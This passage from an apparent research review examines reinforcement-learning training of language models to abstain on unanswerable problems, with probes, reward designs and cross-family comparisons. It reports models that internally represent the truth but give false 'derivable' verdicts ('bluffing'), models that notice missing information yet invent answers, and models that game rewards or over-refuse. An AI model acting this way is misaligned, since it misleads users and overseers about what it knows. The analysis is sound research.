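In *Logic-Verified GRPO*, Gangwani and Bansal use the solver Z3 to check each step of a model's reasoning separately, and the reward rises with the share of valid steps. They trained Qwen2.5-3B this way and tested it on two sets of logic problems, FOLIO and ProntoQA. The trained model correctly identified 55.6% of the "Unknown" conclusions, compared with 41.7% before training and 38.9% after training that rewarded only the final answer. These percentages fit a test with 36 such problems, of which the models would have got 20, 15 and 14 right. If so, the model rewarded for valid steps got just six more problems right than the one rewarded only for the final answer.

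Gangwani and Bansal suggest that the method teaches models to tell a valid proof from the absence of any derivation. But valid steps can only show that something follows. On the twin problem, a model could write "p1 and p2 hold, so p3 holds", earn credit for a valid step, and guess "Unknown" without checking the rule for p4. *Training LLMs with LogicReward for Faithful and Rigorous Reasoning* (2025) also checks that the reasoning uses the information given. That discourages invented premises but would not necessarily reveal that the model had ignored a rule.

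*Rubric as Reward* found a related problem when training the same model with several rewards, some of which included steps checked by Z3. Training improved the qualities that a program could check but worsened those left to judgement, namely how well the model used the premises and how complete its reasoning was. For an underivable conclusion, completeness matters most, since overlooking one rule can make the verdict wrong. Z3 could search for a counterexample, but that would only confirm the label. To test the model's reasoning, the reward would have to require the model to produce the counterexample itself.

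### What a collapsed model still represents

Once a model stops giving the honest verdict, there is no explanation of that verdict to grade, so the evidence has to come from its activations. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded the depth-2 model's activations on 800 Datalog problems at the last token of the prompt, just before the verdict. They trained a probe (a linear classifier) on 70% of the problems, and at the layer they selected, it classified 99% of the rest correctly.

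They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to ten models that had started from this one and collapsed to answering "derivable". The probe separated the two kinds of problem with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a random derivable problem scores higher than a random underivable one, so guessing would give 0.5. At depth 3, where the original probe was only 90% accurate, the AUROC was 0.895 to 0.953 in six collapsed models.

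However, the probe's original cutoff, which classifies a problem as derivable if its score is above zero, no longer worked in the collapsed models. Underivable problems had average scores between −9 and −18 in the models that stayed honest or recovered. In the collapsed models, their averages were between +2 and +13, still well below the +22 to +27 for derivable problems. With the old cutoff, the probe labelled 55% to 98% of underivable problems derivable, much as the collapsed models themselves now did.

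This pattern fits the theory that training shifts one bias shared by all the problems. The model still distinguishes underivable problems from derivable ones, but the underivable ones now fall on the wrong side of its decision threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the model still represents the truth but has stopped reporting it, so they call the collapse bluffing.

The probe could be detecting either derivability or the verdict the model was about to give, because it dates from before training, when the two nearly always matched. The scores later moved towards the new verdict, as they would if the probe partly tracked the verdict. If it did, the remaining gap might mean only that the model leaned less strongly towards "derivable" when that verdict was false. This difference would carry information about the truth, but it would be weaker evidence of bluffing than a separate representation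 of the right answer.

### Reasoning models that notice the flaw and answer anyway

Liu, Liu, Sun and Hu studied the same mismatch in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, using five released reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models unanswerable problems from Song and colleagues' collection and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. Of the 284 unanswerable test problems, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 16.9%, invented an answer to 27.8%, and ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion on the other 55.3%.

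To find out whether the models had noticed the flaw, the researchers interrupted the models' reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had never reached a conclusion, it correctly abstained at one of these points. A model that is asked repeatedly has many chances to say "I don't know", so the researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The explanations were often correct, but the request had already revealed that the problem was unanswerable.

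A probe trained on activations from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems provides evidence that does not depend on such a hint. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and exceeded 80% by the end for most of the models. But by then a model had often written that something was missing, and the probe could be detecting the effect of those words. The result therefore shows that information about whether a problem was answerable was available during the reasoning, but not that the model had recognised the flaw before mentioning it.

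The researchers used the probe to repair the behaviour without further training. When the probe indicates that a problem is probably unanswerable, the method inserts an instruction to assume nothing unstated and to answer "I don't know" if information is missing. It can also end the reasoning early. The table shows percentages before and after the repair.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable | Abstained with right reason | Correct on answerable |
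|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 → 60.9 | 14.4 → 53.2 | 62.0 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 → 73.9 | 19.4 → 61.9 | 69.7 → 67.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 → 78.2 | 48.2 → 69.0 | 66.5 → 65.0 |

The Llama model gave the right reason in about 85% of its abstentions before the repair and 87% afterwards. If the instruction had merely made the model say "I don't know" more often, that share should have fallen. But the instruction mentions undefined operations and missing values, so it also hints at what to look for. Much of the abstention also depended on the instruction, since the same model abstained on only 26.1% of the unanswerable problems without it.

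The probe was still a better trigger for the instruction than the model's own intermediate answers. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's final abstention rate was 73.9% when the probe triggered the instruction and 41.6% when the trigger was the model's first "I don't know" after an interruption. The activations apparently contained useful information that was missing from the intermediate answers.

### Fine-tuned models and factual questions

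*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect after SFT. Llama 3.1 8B admitted ignorance much less often after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, but probes trained before the fine-tuning could still separate answerable questions from ones with false premises. This is the closest parallel to Bottman and Oblomkov's result, though recognising a false premise usually takes factual knowledge rather than deduction.

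They also found that honesty recovered within 60 updates when they trained the model on examples of "I don't know", which they take as a sign that the underlying ability had survived. Their detailed results suggest that part of the recovery came simply from the model refusing more questions, whether or not they were answerable. On the false-premise questions, this kind of retraining raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in detecting unanswerable questions, from 56.5 to 68.6. But the model mostly refused more questions of both kinds, and the gap by which its refusal rate was higher on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones narrowed from 23.3 to 20.9 percentage points. If half of the questions are unanswerable, refusing all of them gives an F1 score of 66.7.

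Their own repair needs only 256 examples. It finds neurons that matter for honesty but not for the new task, resets the most altered ones to their values before fine-tuning, and adjusts them to fit with the rest of the network. Across five tests, the average F1 score rose from 52.0 to 72.8 and the average gap in refusal rates rose from 31.1 to 42.6 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 30.7% to 30.3%. The repair therefore improved discrimination overall, although the gap narrowed to 17.6 points on the false-premise questions.

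The repair is weaker evidence for hidden knowledge than the probes, because it puts back parts of the original model and so could restore an ability that fine-tuning had destroyed. Choosing the right neurons also mattered less than the name "honesty-critical neurons" implies. Using randomly chosen neurons with the same adjustment still raised the average F1 score to 65.4, a gain of about two thirds of the full improvement.

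### From "decodable" to "known"

A probe can succeed for reasons largely unrelated to what the model recognises. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what is already in the activations. The probes described here are linear, which reduces that risk, but even a linear probe can exploit differences in wording. The Datalog twins are closely matched, so they control for this much better than Song and colleagues' altered problems do.

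Information can also be present in a model without affecting its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations may contain leftovers from earlier processing that later steps never use. In an experiment on image models in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a probe could read the number of objects in an image from certain activations in the final layer, but replacing those activations did not change the model's count. Replacing activations in an earlier layer did change the count, although a probe could recover little about the count from them.

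Language models show a similar separation. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between broader and narrower concepts could often be decoded from Qwen3 14B, but the directions that encoded them only weakly controlled the words the model predicted. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a stricter test, which removes the information a probe found and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. Earlier work with this test showed that a probe's accuracy need not indicate how much the model relies on that information.

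A fully collapsed Datalog model gives every problem the same verdict, so the verdict cannot depend on whether the goal is derivable. Removing information about derivability from the activations would therefore reveal nothing. A more useful test would shift the activations for all problems back by the same amount and check whether "underivable" verdicts returned only where they were correct. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this because they used their probe only to read the activations.

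In their lottery runs, the reward ignored the closure. In the four runs that started at a ratio of 0.95, the models still occasionally answered "underivable" between steps 61 and 80, and 84% to 87% of the closures they wrote were valid. The starting model had succeeded on 85% to 95% of its attempts at the same problems, so the ability to write valid closures had declined little, if at all. That ability is better evidence that a model knows nothing follows than the mere presence of the answer in its activations. But these were few attempts, on easier problems than average. Forcing a collapsed model to begin every answer with "underivable" and then checking its closures would show whether it can still write valid ones for the remaining problems.

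## Do the findings hold across model families, sizes and kinds of problem?

Most controlled experiments train Qwen models, which are open, come in small sizes and do well at mathematics. The main remedy, adding unanswerable problems to training, has also worked in Llama and several other families. Other findings depend more on the starting model. For example, training on solvable problems alone had opposite effects on Qwen3 and Llama.

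### One recipe, four starting models

Song and colleagues trained all four of their models with the same algorithm, problems and reward, so differences in the results come from the starting models or from chance. The table shows how often each model abstained on the human-labelled word problems (UMWP) when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, and how quickly its abstention levelled off. The last column gives average accuracy on solvable problems as the share of unanswerable training problems rose from 0% to 50%.

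| Starting model | Abstention | Training steps | Accuracy, 0% → 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | about 50 | 0.50 to 0.53 throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | about 50 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | 100 to 150 | 0.55 → 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.04 | little learning | 0.49 → 0.43 |

The two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models differ mainly in instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned model learned to abstain two to three times as fast, but both ended at nearly the same level. The prompts ask for "I don't know", and a model that already follows requests probably writes it more often at first, which gives training more such answers to reinforce. Llama learned as quickly as the tuned Qwen model but lost more accuracy, nearly a third when half of the problems were unanswerable.

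The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate across the three test sets stayed near 0.15 with 10% unanswerable problems but reached 0.9 with 30%, without losing accuracy. This model is smaller than the others, specialises in mathematics and has no instruction tuning, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences kept its abstention low at 10%.

This jump may occur because a larger share of unanswerable problems narrows the gap in reward between always answering and always abstaining. If the model solves 49% of the solvable problems and cannot yet recognise the unanswerable ones, always answering earns 0.44 points per problem and always abstaining earns 0.10 when 10% of problems are unanswerable. At 30%, they earn 0.34 and 0.30. With the smaller gap, the model can keep saying "I don't know" long enough to learn when that response earns points. The larger Qwen models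 faced a similar gap at 10% and learned anyway, presumably because they could already recognise many of the unanswerable problems. Song and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### A result that reverses in Llama

When Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models only on solvable puzzles and mathematics, without a penalty for false alarms, the models became better at flagging unsolvable problems. But the same training lowered the detection rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 34.6% to 4.1%, while raising the share of solvable problems it solved from 15.9% to 39.6%.

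Training also reduced how often Llama answered "Beyond my capabilities", from 34.5% of all problems to 3.0%. The Qwen3 models gave this answer to fewer than 6% of problems before training and more often afterwards. Llama's detection fell to a level similar to that of Qwen3-1.7B when trained with the penalty, but Llama's run did not use that penalty, so its decline in detection must have another cause.

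Llama's detection rate before training may not have reflected much skill, because its scores on solvable and unsolvable problems added up to only 50.5%. A model could reach 100% while ignoring the premises. Training may therefore have removed a tendency to decline rather than an ability to recognise unsolvable problems.

That habit also lost Llama more reward as it improved. It solved 1% of the easy mazes before training and 67% afterwards, so attempts soon earned far more reward. Qwen3-1.7B earned little from attempts because it solved almost none of the mazes before or after training. But Qwen3-4B improved on both solvable and unsolvable problems, so getting better at solving puzzles does not always make a model worse at detecting unsolvable ones.

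Adding unsolvable problems and the penalty prevented the collapse in Llama. After about 400 steps, Llama solved 51.3% of the solvable problems and detected 58.9% of the unsolvable ones. These rates add up to more than 100%, so it must have called unsolvable problems unsolvable more often than solvable ones. Peng and colleagues did not train Llama on the unsolvable problems without the penalty, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

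The improvement varied by model and problem. By the end, Llama detected every network without a closed route but only 22.0% of the unsolvable number sets in Game24, while Qwen3-4B detected 99.0% of those sets. A model can find the obstacle built into an unsolvable network by inspection, but it has to search through the combinations to tell that a Game24 set is impossible. Differences between families may therefore depend on whether a problem requires noticing a defect or completing a search.

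### Starting skill and the habit of refusing

The effect of rewarding a model for abstaining could depend on how many problems it can already solve, how readily it refuses, or what it learned in earlier training. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the first two in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They used GRPO to train IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned an amount that varied between runs.

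If abstaining earns *a*, then by Chow's rule answering and abstaining earn the same on average when accuracy is (1 + *a*)/2. Before training, without an "I don't know" option, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen 67.5%. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined after training.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even accuracy | Granite, 2B | Qwen3, 4B |
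|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models better tolerate rewards for abstaining. A simpler explanation, suggested by the break-even points, is that Qwen knew more of the answers. Qwen and Granite abstained about equally often while both were above the break-even accuracy, but diverged when it rose to 50%, which was above Granite's accuracy and below Qwen's. This matches Che and colleagues' analysis, in which a model drifts towards refusing everything if its answers lose points on average.

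Granite also lost very little reward by abstaining on every question when abstention earned +0.3. If it had been as selective as it was when abstention earned 0, it would have averaged 0.32 points per question instead of 0.30. Even so, with only one model from each of two families, we can't separate the effect of size from that of family, and the test set had only about 100 questions.

Other experiments give little evidence that size itself is a cause. ANCHOR, which adds a correct derivation to each group, worked much better on the price problems in Qwen3-1.7B than in the larger but older Qwen2.5-3B. Bottman and Oblomkov provide the best direct test of starting skill, in which they sharpened a single Qwen model. Their threshold also fitted the results for Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model.

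Granite's results on mathematics show why the abstention rate before training also matters. The untrained model said "I don't know" to 6.6% of the medical questions but only 0.03% of the mathematics problems. At those rates, about 42% of groups of eight answers contain an abstention in medicine, compared with 0.2% in mathematics. Accordingly, after GRPO with a reward of −0.25, the model abstained on 7.0% of questions in medicine and 0.0% in mathematics.

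Jha and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning Granite to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. With the same reward of −0.25, it now abstained on 81.2% of the mathematics problems. It chose poorly which problems to answer, as only 46% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 66.0% when it answered every problem without this fine-tuning.

In medicine, the same earlier fine-tuning had the opposite effect when abstaining earned 0 points. Granite abstained on 78.0% of the questions without the fine-tuning and on 7.0% with it. Jha and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The experiments show that earlier fine-tuning can greatly change how often a model abstains, but they do not show that a developer could predict whether it will abstain more or less.

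Earlier training on general text, or *pretraining*, is harder to test separately because it is so expensive to repeat.

### Why a result in Qwen needs checking elsewhere

The best-known evidence that model families respond differently to the same reward concerns accuracy in mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained ten Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with GRPO on the same collection of competition problems as Song and colleagues. Some of the rewards carried no useful information. One gave a point to half of the answers at random, and another gave a point only for matching a particular wrong answer.

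On the MATH-500 test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 percentage points when rewarded for correct answers, 24.1 when rewarded for wrong answers and 21.4 when rewarded at random. Llama and OLMo models rarely benefited from the random and wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse. Models within a family behaved similarly, though smaller ones tended to gain less from random rewards.

Shao and colleagues trace part of the Qwen gain to the model's tendency to write solutions as Python code without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 60.9% of its answers right when it did this and 28.0% when it did not. During training, the share of answers written this way rose from 65% to over 90%, even with uninformative rewards.

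A reward that ignores the answer can strengthen a model's existing habits because training limits how much each update can change a token's probability. Shao and colleagues show that this limit favours behaviour that is already likely. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08, so the limit restrains only decreases. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so the likely token gains on average.

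Another explanation, offered by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem word for word.

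Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it. They conclude that spurious rewards only help Qwen retrieve memorised answers. But the new problems are also long calculations, for which writing code without running it may be less useful than it is for competition problems. The experiment therefore does not rule out the explanation that spurious rewards strengthen Qwen's habit of writing such code.

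Later work has not settled the question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorised answers, but it counts a question as leaked whenever the model gets it right only after training, which assumes part of the conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training problems that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen, and links the effect of random rewards to changes in how varied the model's outputs are.

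Memorisation can affect any test that makes a problem unanswerable by deleting part of it, because a model that has memorised the original can fill the gap and give the old answer. Its failure to abstain would reflect memory more than poor reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B, one of Song and colleagues' starting models, restored 21.2% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested abstention.

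Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole loss of abstention in the experiment, since Llama ended at 0.00 on UMWP after standard training. In the published blackboard example, Qwen answered 37 where the original answer was 7, so it was not simply repeating the original solution. Program-generated problems such as the Datalog twins avoid most of this difficulty, because the model cannot have memorised them.

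### Other families and larger models

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* covers the widest range of model families. It compares reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of six models, including OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining relative to their accuracy on answerable questions. The paper attributes the gap to reasoning training, but the models' makers used different mixtures of imitation and reinforcement learning, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

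The paper also reports new GRPO runs on four smaller models: Qwen3, Phi-4-mini and Nemotron 3 Nano, each with about 4 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. The main reward combined correctness with a penalty for reasoning that continued after the model had noted that information was missing. If a model first noted the gap in sentence 5 of 20, for example, the remaining 75% of its reasoning counted as redundant.

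Abstention on unanswerable questions rose in all four models, by 0.175 on average, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. (The paper's summary gives the average gain as 14.7%.) Rewarding correctness alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by a similar amount, 0.02. Adding a length penalty to the correctness reward lowered accuracy by 0.09.

With 60% of questions unanswerable, a model that could not tell answerable from unanswerable questions would always earn more reward by abstaining on everything. None of the four models did this, so they must have distinguished many of the questions. The prompt helped by warning them that information might be missing. The training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

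*TIAR* (2026), another method for training abstention with reinforcement learning, reports gains in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Abstention also depended heavily on the kind of question. Differently trained versions of Llama abstained on 95.7% to 100% of the unanswerable questions in one category of AbstentionBench, but on only 45.6% to 47.0% in another.

### From one kind of problem to another

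Song and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics, then tested them on 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. After training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" to 99% of these questions, compared with 9% after standard training. The other 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so for 94%, Llama for 70% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model for 35%.

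Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned to reason about their own uncertainty. But they left out SelfAware's answerable questions, so they did not measure wrong refusals. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would score 100%.

All three Qwen models abstained more on the unanswerable factual questions than on the mathematics they had trained for. The smallest abstained on 35% of the factual questions and only 4% of the unanswerable word problems. This makes it a serious possibility that the models were declining factual questions whether or not they had answers. Unanswerable factual questions may instead be easier to recognise than unanswerable word problems. Testing the models on a few hundred answerable factual questions would have shown whether they could still answer them.

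Peng and colleagues did include solvable problems when they tested their Qwen3 models on two unfamiliar puzzles. The table gives the percentage of solvable problems solved, then of unsolvable ones detected, before and after the full training.

| Puzzle | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding tiles (8-Puzzle) | 21.6 / 0.0 → 26.4 / 15.8 | 0.8 / 0.0 → 1.2 / 1.0 |
| Who owns what (Zebra Logic) | 2.0 / 69.0 → 8.8 / 87.0 | 9.0 / 36.0 → 5.3 / 47.3 |

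Detection rose on both types of puzzle, but this could be because the models called more puzzles unsolvable overall, including solvable ones. In no case do the final detection and accuracy scores add up to 100%, and the smaller model's accuracy on zebra puzzles fell as its detection rose. After training, Qwen3-4B failed on 91% of the solvable zebra puzzles, though the scores do not show how many of those it wrongly called unsolvable.

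The result for sliding tiles is a little more encouraging. The 4-billion-parameter model improved on both solvable and unsolvable puzzles, though it still failed to recognize five out of six unsolvable ones. Whether the tiles can reach the usual goal arrangement depends on whether the number of pairs in the wrong order is odd or even, a rule that a model cannot learn from mazes and number puzzles. Peng and colleagues did not report transfer results for Llama.

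Arora and colleagues ran a more demanding test, giving 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench to the Qwen3-4B model they had trained on mathematics with GracefulRL. Because 55.3% of the questions had answers, the F1 score penalised wrong refusals. The model's score rose from 0.472 with a prompt that asked for slight caution to 0.677 with the most cautious prompt. A version of Qwen3-4B with ordinary instruction tuning scored 0.590.

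A model can raise this score just by abstaining more. Abstaining on a random half of the pooled questions would give an F1 score of 0.47, and abstaining on all of them would give 0.62. Most of the rise could therefore happen without the model getting better at recognizing unanswerable questions. The final score is slightly above 0.62, but the comparison is approximate because the published scores are averages over 20 datasets. Separate rates of correct and incorrect abstention would show much more clearly what had transferred.

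The comparison with the instruction-tuned model is also uneven, because Arora and colleagues counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" for their own model but used a language model to judge the other one's responses. They also trained their model to abstain on problems that were hard for it, so it may decline a difficult question that has an answer, which AbstentionBench counts as a mistake. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) evaluates Qwen3 4B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B, using a judge that labels "unanswerable" responses separately from other abstentions. That distinction would help show whether a model abstained because information was missing or only because the problem was hard.

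### Strength of the evidence by factor

| Factor | Models tested | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable problems in training | Qwen, Llama, Phi, Nemotron; 1.5B to 8B | More abstention, usually with a small loss of accuracy | Strong, though the share needed varies |
| Solvable problems only | Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama; 1.5B to 8B | Less abstention in Qwen2.5 and Llama, better detection in Qwen3 | Moderate; the rewards also differed |
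| Higher success rate at the start | Qwen, Phi, Granite; 1.5B to 4B | Less risk of collapse under the same reward | Strong in Qwen, moderate elsewhere |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | Faster learning, similar final abstention | Weak; one pair of models |
| Earlier fine-tuning to refuse | Granite, 2B | Large changes in both directions | Weak; small test set |
| Size, apart from skill | Mainly Qwen; 0.6B to 8B | No consistent effect | Weak; few matched comparisons |
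| Family, with uninformative rewards | Qwen, Llama, OLMo; 1.5B to 8B | Large gains in Qwen, few elsewhere | Strong for mathematical accuracy, untested for abstention |
| Transfer to new kinds of problem | Qwen, Llama; 1.5B to 8B | More abstention, uncertain gain in discrimination | Weak; wrong refusals unmeasured or not reported separately |
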